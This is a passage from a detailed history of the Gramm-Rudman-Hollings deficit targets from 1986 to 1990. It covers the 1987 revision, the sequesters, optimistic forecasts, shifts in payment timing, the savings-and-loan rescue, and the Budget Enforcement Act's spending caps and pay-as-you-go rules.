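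In October, Congress enacted a package of budget savings, a tax reform and a spending bill for the year. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that these laws would have lowered the FY1987 deficit to about $151 billion under the assumptions of the previous August. That was inside the margin, and FY1987 passed without a sequester. The laws reduced the projected deficit by $32 billion in FY1987, but by only $9 billion in FY1988 and almost nothing in FY1989. The average saving from FY1988 to FY1991 was $6 billion a year.

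By January 1987, CBO had raised its FY1987 deficit projection to $174 billion. Weaker economic assumptions added $10 billion, and higher estimates for farm support, health programs, failed banks and other items added $13 billion. The projected deficit was now $30 billion above the target, but the date for the test had passed.

Even so, a deficit of $174 billion would have been $47 billion lower than the year before. CBO attributed about half of the expected fall, roughly $23 billion, to one-time factors. It listed government asset sales, the shifting of payments into neighboring years, and a temporary gain from the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was supposed to leave revenue unchanged overall but raised extra money at first. A Medicare rule shows how much timing could matter. On 15 August 1986, the day of the snapshot, the agency that ran Medicare published a rule ending regular interim payments.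 This lowered FY1987 outlays by $3.5 billion, although those payments are advances on bills that Medicare would mostly have to pay anyway.

The actual deficit was $149.7 billion, $5.7 billion above the target. It was still well below CBO's January projection, mainly because revenue was $20 billion higher than expected. According to Poterba and colleagues, the deficit fell by $71.5 billion in one year, as receipts rose by $85 billion and outlays by only $13.5 billion.

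CBO's estimate of $23 billion in one-time gains applied to the $47 billion fall in the deficit that it expected in January, but the actual fall was larger. If the estimate is about right, one-time gains explain roughly a third of the actual fall, and without them the deficit would have been about $173 billion. The share would be higher if some of the unexpected revenue was also temporary. FY1987 still brought real progress, since spending grew by only 1.4 percent, less than inflation. But much of what brought the deficit so close to the target would not recur in FY1988, when the target was due to fall by another $36 billion.

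### The 1987 Act

The FY1988 target was $108 billion, and CBO's January baseline put the deficit at $169 billion. A sequester that closed the $61 billion gap would have cut defense programs by 14 percent and other programs subject to it by 20 percent. For FY1989 to FY1991, the baseline deficit exceeded the targets by an average of about $100 billion a year. A sequester would therefore have had to be far larger than the one in 1986, and Congress would have had to vote for it.

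Congress again used a debt-limit bill to change the rules. The Senate adopted an amendment from Phil Gramm that rewrote much of the 1985 Act, and Reagan signed the final bill on 29 September 1987, two days before FY1988 began. *Public Law 100-119* (1987) opens by raising the debt limit to $2.8 trillion. Its deficit provisions are called the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Reaffirmation Act.

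The new Act made the cuts automatic again by giving OMB the power to trigger them. The president can dismiss OMB's director, so this arrangement met the Court's objection. CBO still wrote a report, but it was only advisory, though OMB had to give it "due regard". In case the courts rejected this procedure too, the Act included another fallback that let Congress start a sequester by passing CBO's report as a joint resolution.

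According to the Congressional Research Service, OMB had to use CBO's technical assumptions and methods when it calculated the cuts, and explain any differences between its report and CBO's. Congress also wrote more detailed rules for the baseline. One rule required forecasters to assume full funding for benefit programs that depend on yearly appropriations, an issue that had put CBO's and OMB's estimates $1.7 billion apart in August 1986. But OMB could still choose its own economic forecast, and nobody would average its result with CBO's.

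In August 1986, Congress needed to save $9.4 billion to avoid a sequester, based on the average of OMB's and CBO's deficit projections. Under OMB's projection alone, $2.2 billion would have been enough. The House had insisted on GAO's role in 1985 because it did not trust OMB, but in 1987 Congress gave OMB the decision.

### The old and new schedules

The 1987 Act moved the date for a balanced budget from FY1991 to FY1993. The table shows the new targets, the original ones and CBO's January 1987 baseline, all in billions of dollars.

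| Fiscal year | Original target | Revised target | Fall from the previous year's revised target | Baseline deficit, January 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | 171.9 | n/a | n/a |
| 1987 | 144 | 144 | 27.9 | 174 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 0 | 169 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 8 | 162 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 36 | 134 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 36 | 109 |
| 1992 | none | 28 | 36 | 85 |
| 1993 | none | 0 | 28 | n/a |
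| Total | 531.9 | 787.9 | | |

The $10 billion margin still applied from FY1989 to FY1992. Some published tables add it to the revised targets, which makes the FY1989 target look like $146 billion instead of $136 billion.

The original schedule allowed deficits totaling $531.9 billion, and the revised one allowed $787.9 billion, an increase of $256 billion or 48 percent. The percentage understates the change because it includes FY1986 and FY1987, which had the same targets in both schedules and were over or nearly over when Reagan signed the new Act. From FY1988 onward, the old targets allowed deficits of $216 billion and the new ones allowed $472 billion, more than twice as much.

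The Congressional Research Service describes the yearly decreases in the new schedule as similar to those in the old one, but that is true only from FY1990 onward. The target did not fall in FY1988, and it fell by only $8 billion in FY1989, which began five weeks before the presidential election of November 1988. The first $36 billion decrease was set for FY1990. By then Reagan would have left office, and voters would have chosen a new House and a third of the Senate. Of the $144 billion reduction in the target required after FY1988, $136 billion was due after the election.

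Savings were still necessary even with a smaller fall in the target. The baseline deficit for FY1988 was above the $144 billion target, and in its first report under the new rules, on 20 October 1987, OMB (1987) called for a reduction of $23 billion. But the new targets required much smaller savings than the old ones. Using the January baseline, Congress would have needed savings of $358 billion over FY1988 to FY1991 to meet the original targets, compared with $130 billion to meet the revised ones.

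### Whether the looser targets were more credible

The case for the new schedule is that the old one had stopped working as a threat. The sequester could force a compromise only if members of Congress believed it might happen, and few could have believed that Congress would let 20 percent cuts fall on domestic programs when it could pass a law to cancel them. A sequester of about $25 billion, roughly what the new FY1988 target implied, would have been painful, but Congress might have allowed it. On this view, a loose target that people expect the government to enforce reduces the deficit more than a strict one they expect it to abandon.

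There was also an economic reason to go more slowly. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the FY1986 deficit, adjusted for unemployment, at 4.4 percent of the economy's potential output. The original FY1988 target would have reduced it to 1.8 percent, a fall of 2.6 percentage points in two years. In February 1986, CBO had described a fall of about 1.5 points in one year as the third largest since the mid-1950s and warned that such an abrupt change could temporarily slow the economy. Keeping the FY1988 target at $108 billion would have required two very large reductions in a row.

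The schedule's credibility also mattered outside Congress. CBO had attributed part of the fall in long-term interest rates in late 1985 to investors' expectation that the government would borrow less. Lower rates reduce the government's interest bill, so investors' belief in the schedule can itself help reduce the deficit. Investors who expect Congress to abandon the schedule have no reason to accept lower rates.

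However, the revision also weakened the new targets. Congress had shown that it would change the schedule when a target became too hard to meet, and any later Congress facing a $36 billion step could do the same. The new schedule made another change more likely because it put almost all of the difficult steps into years when different people might be in charge, and they would have less reason to defend a schedule they had not chosen.

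The $108 billion target for FY1988 was clearly out of reach, so the argument for a credible target justifies raising it. That argument does less to justify how the later reductions were spread out. If Congress had kept $144 billion for FY1988 and then lowered the target by equal amounts until FY1993, each step would have been $28.8 billion, compared with as much as $36 billion in the actual schedule. The FY1989 target would have been about $115 billion instead of $136 billion. That schedule would have reached balance in the same year and allowed $40 billion less in total deficits, but it would also have required a substantial reduction before the election.

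## 1988 and 1989: meeting the targets on paper

### The stock market crash and the 1987 budget deal

On 19 October 1987, three weeks after Reagan signed the revised deficit targets, the Dow Jones index fell by 508 points. The next day, Reagan issued an initial sequester order for FY1988 because OMB projected a deficit of $163 billion, $19 billion above the new target. The crash pushed Congress and the White House to negotiate a replacement for the automatic cuts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiators Fail to Reduce Deficit*, the negotiators feared that if the cuts took effect, investors would conclude that Washington had lost control of the deficit, and share prices would fall again.

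The order would have cut defense programs, except military personnel, by 10.5 percent and the other programs it covered by 8.5 percent. Many Republicans said they preferred this to a deal that raised taxes, but the defense figure made some of them reconsider. David Dreier, a California Republican, had been inclined to accept the sequester until he saw that figure. The law's sponsors had meant the threat of cuts to push members toward a deal, although the stock market crash was also pushing them toward one.

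The negotiators agreed on 20 November, the day the final order was due. Reagan announced the deal that day but still issued the order, because only a signed law could stop it. The deal promised savings of $30 billion in FY1988 and $46 billion in FY1989. *A Decade of Budget Summitry*, a Tax Foundation review (Merski, 1990), puts tax and other revenue increases at $28 billion of the two-year total. Thomas Foley, the House Democrat who chaired the talks, said at the announcement that the plan contained no "budgetary gimmicks" (Reagan Library, 1987). Bob Packwood, a Republican senator who had helped negotiate it, was quoted at the time calling it "a miserable little pittance" (*U.S. Budget package too little, too late*, Papers Past).

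Congress enacted the deal in December, in a law that also rescinded both sequester orders and restored the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* records that the cuts were in force for nine weeks, from 20 October to 22 December. They had little effect in that time because agencies could keep spending at the normal rate and make the cuts later in the year if Congress did not cancel them.

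The FY1988 deficit was $155.1 billion, $11 billion above the target and $5 billion more than the year before. Merski counts the increase against the deal and argues that budget summits may have done more harm than good. But the deficit was heading for about $180 billion without a deal, so it ended up about $25 billion lower, which is most of the reduction the negotiators had promised for the first year.

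### Optimistic forecasts

The FY1989 target was $136 billion, and the $10 billion margin put the trigger for a sequester at $146 billion. In mid-October 1988, OMB projected a deficit of $145.5 billion, so there was no sequester. Four days earlier, CBO had projected $151.8 billion, which would have required cuts of $15.8 billion. The $6.3 billion gap between the projections was small relative to the budget, less than three quarters of 1 percent of total spending or revenue according to OMB's *Final Sequester Report, Fiscal Year 1989* (1988), but it was more than ten times the $0.5 billion by which OMB's figure cleared the trigger.

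Most of the gap came from interest rates. OMB assumed that three-month Treasury bill rates would average 5.6 percent in FY1989. Rates instead rose from an average of 6.7 percent in calendar year 1988 to 8.1 percent in 1989, according to figures that Reischauer (1990), by then CBO's director, gave the Senate Budget Committee. The actual deficit was $152.1 billion, close to CBO's projection. It would have been further above OMB's if revenue had not come in about $17 billion higher than OMB expected.

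The two offices also disagreed about how fast the Pentagon would spend its money, and CBO's estimate of defense outlays was $4.7 billion higher. Congress had tried to stop OMB from manipulating such estimates with a rule in the 1987 Act. The assumed rate at which new defense money turned into outlays could not change by more than half a percentage point from one year's sequester report to the next. The rule backfired a year later, when OMB's own methods implied faster defense spending. Because the rule tied OMB to the previous year's rate, it had to lower its FY1990 deficit estimate by $4 billion.

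It is harder to show that the targets made forecasts worse. In a Treasury staff paper, *Government Forecasts and Budget Projections*, Plesko (1987) compared OMB's and CBO's forecasts with the results up to 1986 and found no systematic bias over two to three years. Plesko suggested that political pressures on a forecast might cancel out. Assuming lower inflation, for example, reduces projected pension payments but also projected tax receipts. The targets probably weakened that balance, because the penalty depended only on the deficit, so everyone who wanted to avoid a sequester wanted a lower deficit forecast.

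Reischauer's testimony compared actual deficits over ten years with those in Congress's budget resolutions. The actual deficit was higher every year, by an average of $40.2 billion, and optimistic economic assumptions accounted for 43 percent of the error. However, the largest errors from economic assumptions were in FY1982 and FY1983, before the targets existed. These assumptions made the projected deficit $15 billion too low in FY1987, $8 billion too low in FY1988, and $20 billion too high in FY1989.

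Technical errors, which come from estimates such as how quickly agencies spend money or how many banks fail, follow a different pattern. They added an average of about $8 billion a year to the deficit from FY1980 to FY1986, and $18 billion a year from FY1987 to FY1989. Three years are too few to prove much, and some of the error came from bank failures that were hard to predict. Still, technical estimates attract less attention than growth forecasts, so it was easier to make them optimistic without being challenged.

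### The April 1989 deal and asset sales

George Bush became president in January 1989 after promising not to raise taxes, and the FY1990 target was $36 billion lower than FY1989's. On 14 April he and congressional leaders announced a plan for a deficit of $99.4 billion, just under the $100 billion target. The Los Angeles Times' *President Announces Broad Budget Accord* (1989) reported that the plan contained about $27 billion in savings and left many decisions for later. The plan also assumed that growth would stay strong while inflation and interest rates dropped sharply, which most economists doubted.

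About half of the savings, $14.2 billion, were to come from new revenue. The negotiators agreed to raise $5.3 billion of this from taxes without agreeing on which ones. Bush proposed to raise it by cutting the tax rate on capital gains, the profits from selling investments, on the theory that people would then sell more. Democrats did not believe a tax cut would raise money and opposed it as a gift to the wealthy. Lloyd Bentsen, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, called the plan "a marginal agreement" and refused to join the announcement.

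The remaining $8.9 billion was to come from sales of government assets, fees for federal services and stricter tax enforcement. After the asset sales of FY1987, Congress had provided in the 1987 Act that a sale or an early loan repayment would count toward the target only if it was routine or if a law had already required it by 17 September 1987. Because of this rule, the Congressional Budget Office's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1990* (1989) left out $0.5 billion in expected early repayments of rural electrification loans.

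### Moving payments and receipts between years

The 1987 Act also banned credit for most savings that came from moving a payment or receipt into a neighboring fiscal year. In 1989 the government found a way around the ban. The Pentagon paid its personnel on Friday 29 September instead of Sunday 1 October, the first day of FY1990, so the cost counted toward FY1989. The government also sent some crop-support payments to farmers before the end of September. Together the two changes moved $4 billion of the deficit from FY1990 to FY1989, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers Become Masters of Illusion When It Comes to Gramm-Rudman Law*. The increase in the FY1989 deficit had no consequences, because the test for that year had taken place a year earlier.

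CBO explained that the ban did not apply because it covered only shifts that resulted from new laws or regulations, and the administration had made these changes without either. A Washington Post editorial reprinted in Budget Counsel's *Shifts From One Year to Another* (1990) described the floating payday as "cutting the budget deficit without cutting the budget".

Congress used similar methods in the savings package it passed at the end of 1989. According to Reischauer, $7 billion of the package's savings would occur only in FY1990. Of this, $3 billion came from collecting payroll taxes and some excise taxes faster, and $4 billion came from accounting changes and shifts in timing, including taking the Postal Service off the budget. Foreign governments also paid $2 billion early for American weapons. Together, that session's budget laws reduced the projected deficit by $12 billion in FY1990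 but by only $5 billion in FY1991, when the target was due to fall by another $36 billion.

### Laws passed after the snapshot and the savings-and-loan rescue

In November 1989, Congress repealed a recent expansion of Medicare that covered very large medical bills. Many elderly people disliked the charges that paid for it. These charges were bringing in money faster than the program was paying benefits, so the repeal added about $5 billion to the FY1990 deficit. The increase didn't count in that year's test because the final sequester report had come out a month earlier.

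The rescue of the savings-and-loan industry was a much larger cost that escaped the test. Savings and loans are banks that specialize in mortgages, and many of them failed in the 1980s. The government had insured their deposits, so it had to cover the losses. In the summer of 1989, Congress provided $50 billion and divided it in a way that suited the deficit targets.

The rescue law allowed the government to spend up to $20 billion before FY1989 ended on 30 September, too late to trigger a sequester for that year. Some of this money was not spent until FY1990 and added to that year's deficit. The other $30 billion was for FY1990 and FY1991, when it could have triggered cuts. Congress set up the Resolution Funding Corporation to borrow this money outside the budget. The Congressional Budget Office wrote in January 1990 that this arrangement effectively excluded $20 billion of rescue spending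 in FY1990 and $10 billion in FY1991 from its deficit projections.

The accounting also treated the money that the corporation borrowed as income when it reached the Treasury, without counting the borrowing itself. OMB calculated that the rescue law reduced the FY1990 deficit by $12.8 billion.

A reasonable argument supported keeping the rescue out of the test, which would have meant counting it as zero rather than as a $12.8 billion saving. Reischauer (1990) told a House subcommittee in April that the money should appear in the budget totals but mostly not count toward the targets, because it does not affect national saving the way most federal spending does. Cutting other programs because savings and loans had failed would also have made little sense.

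### The Social Security surplus

The Social Security trust funds were taking in more than they paid out, to prepare for the baby boomers' retirement. CBO expected a surplus of $66 billion in FY1990, which reduced its projected deficit from $204 billion to $138 billion. About $16 billion of the surplus was interest that the Treasury owed the trust funds, so the program's net income from outside the government was closer to $50 billion.

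In September 1989, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Deeper, Deeper in the Budget Hole* called counting the Social Security surplus "the biggest charade of all". The 1985 Act had openly included Social Security in the calculation, so the practice was not an evasion like the moved payday. Reischauer defended it on economic grounds, arguing that the deficit matters mainly because it uses up private savings that could otherwise pay for investment, and that a Social Security surplus offsets this as much as any other surplus does.

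The critics were asking whether current taxes covered current programs, and on that measure the government was much further from balance than the targets implied. CBO expected the Social Security surplus to reach $128 billion by FY1995, so it would have covered a growing share of the gap each year. Gramm planned to propose leaving Social Security out of the calculation from FY1993. This would have added more than $100 billion to the measured deficit, so he also planned to raise the targets again and delay a balanced budget until the end of the century.

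### The sequester of October 1989

In August 1989 OMB projected a FY1990 deficit of $116.2 billion, and Bush issued an initial order that withheld money from 1 October. Congress needed to save only about $6 billion to bring the projection down to the $110 billion trigger. It was working on a package of tax and benefit changes that would have saved more than that on paper, but members had added other measures, including the capital gains tax cut, child care and changes to Medicare. On Friday 13 October the Senate dropped most of these additions and passed a shorter bill. The House had already passed a version with the capital gains cut, and the two chambers did not settle their differences by Monday's deadline.

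On 16 October Bush ordered $16.1 billion in cuts, enough to reach the target itself. The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Sequester Report, Fiscal Year 1990* (1989) and CBO's report from six days earlier show how much depended on which office made the estimate.

| FY1990 | OMB | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit under the laws of 1 January 1989 ($ billion) | 127.1 | 136.0 |
| Effect of later laws and regulations ($ billion) | -11.0 | +5.3 |
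| Final projected deficit ($ billion) | 116.1 | 141.3 |
| Required cut ($ billion) | 16.1 | 41.3 |
| Cut in defense programs (percent) | 4.3 | 10.7 |
| Cut in other exposed programs (percent) | 5.3 | 15.6 |

OMB again assumed faster growth than CBO (2.4 percent compared with 1.9 percent) and lower interest rates. But about two-thirds of the $25 billion gap came from how the two offices counted the year's new laws and regulations. The savings-and-loan rescue was probably the main reason, since OMB's $12.8 billion credit for it was by far the largest item on its list. Without that credit, OMB's figures would have required a sequester of about $29 billion.

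Few people feared a $16 billion cut. The day before the order, OMB director Richard Darman said on television that the sequester might be "the best available alternative. At least it's real". Dan Rostenkowski, the Democrat who chaired the House tax committee, wanted to drop the savings package and keep the automatic cuts. He said, "Make them permanent and make them hurt." Most agencies had ignored the provisional cuts since 1 October because they expected Congress to reverse them.

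Bush (1989), in *Statement on Deficit Reduction in Fiscal Year 1990*, compared the sequester with the bills before Congress on 2 November. Once his staff excluded shifts in payment dates and accounting changes, the Senate bill saved $8.3 billion, the House bill $1.9 billion and the sequester $16.1 billion. Bush said he was prepared to run the government under the sequester until Congress passed something better, even though the sponsors had designed its automatic cuts to be worse than any compromise.

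The full sequester lasted until 19 December, about nine weeks after the final order. The savings package enacted that day cancelled the order and replaced it with a sequester 130/365 as large, as if the original cuts had applied for 130 days of the year. Bush issued the new order on 27 December and backdated it to 16 October. The cuts fell to 1.5 percent for defense and 1.4 percent for other programs subject to the sequester. The expected saving fell to $5.75 billion, and then to $4.55 billion after adjustments under another rule in the Act.

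GAO's *Budget Issues* (1991) examined five civilian agencies and found that the sequester had done them little harm. Their budgets had grown that year, and most accounts lost less than the full sequester percentage. The agencies mostly postponed expansions and improvements rather than cutting core services.

The reduced sequester and the other savings were supposed to bring the projected deficit below $110 billion. A few weeks later, in January 1990, OMB raised its estimate to $122 billion. That was above the trigger, but the Act did not provide for a second test. That month, GAO's *Deficit Reductions for Fiscal Year 1990* (1990) certified that OMB and the president had followed the law, but added that compliance "does not necessarily result in meaningful deficit reduction".

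### Why the FY1990 target was out of reach

By April 1990 CBO expected a FY1990 deficit of $159 billion, $59 billion above the target, and the final deficit was even higher. Reischauer told the House subcommittee what had caused the gap.

Roughly a third, or about $20 billion, resulted from decisions by Congress and the president. They had not fully carried out the April 1989 deal, and they had enacted costly laws outside it, mainly the Medicare repeal, the savings-and-loan rescue, and aid for drought and other disasters.

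The remaining $39 billion or so came from revised economic and technical estimates. CBO had projected almost half of these revisions at the time of the deal, but Congress had not accepted its figures. Most of the later revisions concerned the savings-and-loan rescue. The Resolution Trust Corporation, the agency that took over failed savings and loans, was borrowing from the Treasury to hold their assets until it could sell them.

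On these figures, bad luck explains only about a third of the gap. CBO had already forecast another third by April 1989. A plan that used CBO's numbers would have needed nearly $20 billion more in savings to bring the deficit down to $100 billion, when the negotiators could not agree on how to raise $5.3 billion in taxes.

### Hollings's complaint and the case for the law

Ernest Hollings, one of the law's three sponsors, complained in October 1989 that it was supposed to be a sword, but "we're using it as a shield to hide behind". As long as the projected deficit met the target, members of Congress could tell voters that they had obeyed the law, and they faced less pressure to reduce actual borrowing. Hollings later recalled telling the Senate that he wanted "a divorce" from the law and that his colleagues should "just call it Gramm-Rudman" (WUKY, 2013).

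Others thought the targets themselves encouraged this. Robert Matsui, a California Democrat, said Congress had set targets it knew it could not meet, so members had to look for ways around them. Pete Domenici, a Republican who supported the law, conceded that trying to meet one year's target sometimes made later deficits worse. Gramm disagreed: "I don't think we can blame the mechanism. We have to blame ourselves."

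The Christian Science Monitor's *Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Is a Success* accepted that the government had used optimistic forecasts and moved payments around, but argued that the law still imposed discipline because politicians could flout the targets "only partially". Reischauer listed the law's defects but reached a similar view. Congress had wanted to expand domestic programs, but the spending on them that it set each year had grown no faster than the economy since 1985. He concluded that the law's main effect had been "to restrain new spending initiatives".

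The Senate showed that restraint on 13 October 1989, when it removed new programs and tax breaks from its bill to meet the target. But reporters expected many of these measures to return in later bills, and the Medicare repeal passed the next month despite its cost. A limit on new programs also could not bring down a deficit that came mostly from existing laws.

Reischauer doubted that the sequester would be as useful in the future. It had been a serious threat to Reagan because half of its cuts would fall on defense, but by April 1990 the Bush administration was proposing sizable defense cuts of its own.

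## 1990: the targets are replaced by limits on new decisions

### The gap for FY1991

Bush's FY1991 budget, sent to Congress in January 1990, projected a deficit of $61 billion, just under the $64 billion target. In March, Reischauer (1990) told the House Ways and Means Committee that the same proposals would leave a deficit of $131 billion. About $26 billion of the difference came from economic assumptions. For example, the administration expected three-month Treasury bill rates to average 5.4 percent in 1991, while CBO expected 7.2 percent. Another $29 billion came from the savings-and-loan rescue and other deposit insurance costs. The administration had deliberately left out the Resolution Trust Corporation's borrowing.

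The economy and the savings and loan rescue both turned out worse than expected. Growth slowed to an annual rate of 1.2 percent in the spring, and economists later dated the start of a recession to July. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August pushed up oil prices. The Resolution Trust Corporation was closing failed institutions faster than forecasters had assumed. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The 1990 Budget Agreement* (1990), FY1990 ended with a deficit of $220 billion, more than twice that year's target. Deposit insurance accounted for $58 billion of it.

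Meanwhile the target fell by another $36 billion, as the 1987 schedule required. In October 1989 OMB had projected a deficit $16.1 billion above the target, and a year later the projected excess was $83.3 billion. The lower target accounted for more than half of that $67 billion increase. Even if the projected deficit had stayed the same, the required cut would have more than tripled.

The rescue added less to the deficit projected for the test than to the actual deficit. The Congressional Budget Office's *Initial Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) explained in August that neither office's projection included enough money to deal with the hundreds of insolvent institutions, because Congress had not yet provided it. Including that money would have raised the projected FY1991 deficit above $230 billion.

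### An $83 billion sequester

In its final report in October, OMB projected a deficit of $147.3 billion. This was far outside the margin and required a sequester of $83.3 billion, split equally as before.

| FY1991 | CBO, August 1990 | OMB, October 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected deficit ($ billion) | 165.2 | 147.3 |
| Deficit target ($ billion) | 64 | 64 |
| Required cut ($ billion) | 101.2 | 83.3 |
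| Half of the cut ($ billion) | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| Cut in exposed defense programs (percent) | 41.8 | 34.7 |
| Cut in other exposed programs (percent) | 38.0 | 31.6 |

According to CBO's report, the percentages were so high because the sequester could apply to only $121.2 billion of the $306.1 billion in projected defense outlays. The rest was military pay, which Bush had exempted, or money that the Pentagon had already committed. Taking $50.6 billion from the $121.2 billion meant a cut of 41.8 percent. Without the exemption for military pay, the cut would have been 25 percent.

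The government expected to spend $982.3 billion outside defense, of which $121.3 billion was subject to the uniform cut. CBO added $6.4 billion of the next year's farm payments, which the order could also reduce, for a total of $127.7 billion. Medicare and a few other protected programs supplied about $2 billion of the cuts, and the remaining $48.6 billion came to 38 percent of that total.

OMB's smaller excess led to smaller percentage cuts, but they were still six to eight times those of October 1989. A test that counted the full cost of the savings-and-loan rescue would have required cuts of at least $166 billion, or roughly two-thirds of the spending subject to sequester.

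### From the summit to the final package

The administration and congressional leaders began budget talks in May. The Congressional Record Index (1990) lists an article titled "Forced Cuts Could Exceed $80 Billion, Darman Says" under 19 June. On 26 June, Bush gave up his campaign promise not to raise taxes, accepting in a short written statement that a deal would have to include tax revenue increases.

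In April 1990 the Heritage Foundation urged Bush to refuse new taxes and use the sequester if necessary. He had used the sequester for nine weeks in late 1989, but those cuts were about 5 percent. By August 1990 he was sending troops to the Persian Gulf, and the sequester would have cut a third of the defense money subject to it that year.

On 30 September, after almost five months of talks, the negotiators announced a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. The House voted it down on 5 October, 254 to 179. Many Republicans objected to the tax increases, and many Democrats objected to the Medicare cuts and to fuel taxes that would fall on people with ordinary incomes. The government's temporary funding ran out at midnight, Bush vetoed an extension, and agencies sent some employees home without pay. The House adopted a modified budget resolution on 8 October, and the Senate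 followed the next day.

Congress approved the final package on the weekend of 27 and 28 October, and Bush signed it on 5 November. It relied more on taxes on high earners, and less on fuel taxes and Medicare cuts, than the rejected plan had. CBO estimated the savings as follows, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

| Savings, FY1991 to FY1995 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Tax increases | 158 |
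| Cuts in direct spending, including new fees | 80 |
| Discretionary cuts already enacted | 48 |
| Further discretionary cuts needed to stay within the new spending caps | 149 |
| Lower interest on the debt | 60 |
| Total | 496 |

High earners would pay $40 billion more in income tax, partly through a new 31 percent bracket. Taxes on telephone service, tobacco, alcohol, luxury goods and air travel would raise $41 billion, and an extra five cents a gallon on motor fuel would raise $25 billion. The largest spending cut outside defense was $43 billion from Medicare, including $33 billion from lower payments to doctors and hospitals. The discretionary changes already enacted cut defense by $91 billion and increased other discretionary spending by $43 billion.

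Congress therefore enacted about two-thirds of the savings in the package itself. The other third depended on future Congresses keeping discretionary spending under the caps. The April 1989 deal had left even the choice of taxes for later.

The 1990 package saved $163 billion in FY1995 but only $35 billion in FY1991, less than half of what the sequester would have cut that year. If Congress had passed the package but kept the 1987 targets, the projected deficit would still have been nearly $50 billion too high, and the law would have required a sequester as well.

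Critics doubted that the plan would fulfill its supporters' hope of balancing the budget by 1995. Mitchell (1990), in *The Budget Summit Agreement, Part V*, a Heritage Foundation critique, noted that the negotiators expected long-term interest rates to fall to 5.3 percent, the lowest since 1967. CBO's October forecast for 1995 was 6.5 percent, and private forecasters expected 7.9 percent.

### Whether anyone believed the threat

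As the talks were ending, the Los Angeles Times asked seven analysts in *Ax Gramm-Rudman-Hollings?* whether the law had helped. Claude Barfield of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought it had helped bring the administration and Congress together. Lester Thurow, an MIT economist, said that in effect "we've already scrapped Gramm-Rudman." He thought the negotiators were serious because Germany and Japan, which had been lending the United States much of the money it borrowed, now needed that money at home. Robert Kuttner, a writer on economics, thought the law had made sense in 1985 but had since become a way for each side to shift responsibility.

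In October 1990, neither Congress nor Bush was willing to let the cuts happen. Five laws from that month, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reports and orders*, each suspended the sequester for a few days while Congress worked on the budget. The law of 9 October covered any FY1991 order issued "before, on, or after" that date. Congress had therefore already suspended the full cuts when Bush ordered them on 15 October (*Final Order for Emergency Deficit Control Measures for Fiscal Year 1991*, 1990). The November law then rescinded the order completely, whereas in 1989 Congress had kept about a third of the cuts (Budget Counsel, *Budget Process Law Annotated*, 1993).

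The same dates also support Barfield's view. The first suspension became law on 1 October, the day after the negotiators announced their plan. It ran out on 5 October, the day the House rejected the plan, and the next one became law on the day the Senate adopted the new budget resolution. None of the five suspensions lasted more than ten days. Congress and Bush could have cancelled the sequester with one law, but they kept bringing it back until they had a deal. Agencies also took the sequester more seriously than in 1989, when most had ignored the provisional cuts. By late September members of Congress were putting articles about furlough planning into the Congressional Record.

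It is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the sequester, because the government's temporary funding expired on the same dates. The House adopted its second resolution three days into a funding lapse, which was a more immediate problem than cuts that Congress could suspend. The prospect of $83 billion in cuts probably helps explain why the talks started in the spring and why Bush gave way on taxes in June, months before any funding deadline. But the threat did not make Congress meet the target. The negotiators avoided the sequester partly by reducing the deficit and partly by changing the law.

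### Caps on discretionary spending

The new rules were in the Budget Enforcement Act, one part of the larger law that contained the savings. Budget Counsel's *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990* (1990) reproduces the Act's text. The Act set separate spending caps for defense, international and domestic programs for FY1991 through FY1993, and a single cap for all discretionary spending for FY1994 and FY1995. Each cap limited both the spending authority Congress granted and the outlays expected that year.

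If appropriations for a category exceeded its cap, the president had to cut that category by a uniform percentage within 15 days after Congress ended its session. Excess domestic spending could no longer cause cuts in defense, and savings in defense could not pay for domestic programs until FY1994.

Under the Act, a spending bill that broke a cap after the yearly test but before July also triggered a new sequester, 15 days after the bill became law. If Congress passed the bill in July or later, when little of the fiscal year was left to cut, the Act instead lowered the next year's cap by the excess.

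OMB adjusted the caps each year for inflation, raising them if prices had risen faster than the Act assumed and lowering them if prices had risen more slowly. Extra allowances covered items such as tax enforcement and the cancellation of debts owed by Egypt and Poland. Outlays could also exceed a cap by a limited amount, up to $2.5 billion for defense in the first three years, as long as the authority to spend stayed within the cap. CBO explained that this allowance protected Congress when the CBO estimates it relied on differed from OMB's, which determined whether a sequester happened.

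### Pay-as-you-go

As enacted, PAYGO required that new laws on taxes and direct spending, taken together, not increase the deficit in any year from FY1992 to FY1995. Meyers (1990) had analyzed the idea as a proposed reform before the 1990 talks, in *Pay-As-You-Go Budgeting*, a CBO memorandum from March.

OMB kept a running total, called the scorecard, of what each new law would cost or save. Suppose Congress passed a tax cut that would cost $5 billion in the coming year and a change in farm payments that would save $3 billion. The scorecard would show a net cost of $2 billion. If Congress ended its session without offsetting that $2 billion, the president had to cut the same amount from direct spending programs. Social Security was exempt, and Medicare could lose no more than 4 percent. The sequester never raised taxes, so an unfunded tax cut could lead to benefit cuts.

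According to the Congressional Research Service, laws that Congress passed after OMB's final report went on the next session's scorecard. Congress would therefore have had to offset a late measure like the Medicare repeal of November 1989, even if it did so in the next session. But PAYGO did not cover the growth of existing programs. If Medicare's costs rose by $10 billion because more people became ill, Congress did not have to offset the increase.

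### Emergencies

Spending did not count against a cap if both the president and Congress designated it as an emergency, and the same exemption applied to PAYGO. The Act's definitions do not include "emergency". Requiring both designations prevented either side from using the exemption alone, but it did not limit spending when both wanted to spend more. Budget Counsel's *Section 253 of BBEDCA from Compilation of Laws 1996* (1996) shows that by the mid-1990s the PAYGO exemption no longer covered aid for crop disasters.

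The Act itself exempted the extra cost of Operation Desert Shield, the American deployment to the Gulf, but not the cost of the Pentagon's normal operations. Under the old targets, that extra cost would have increased the projected deficit and required deeper cuts elsewhere, unless Congress declared war or voted to change the rules.

### Deficit targets that moved with the forecast

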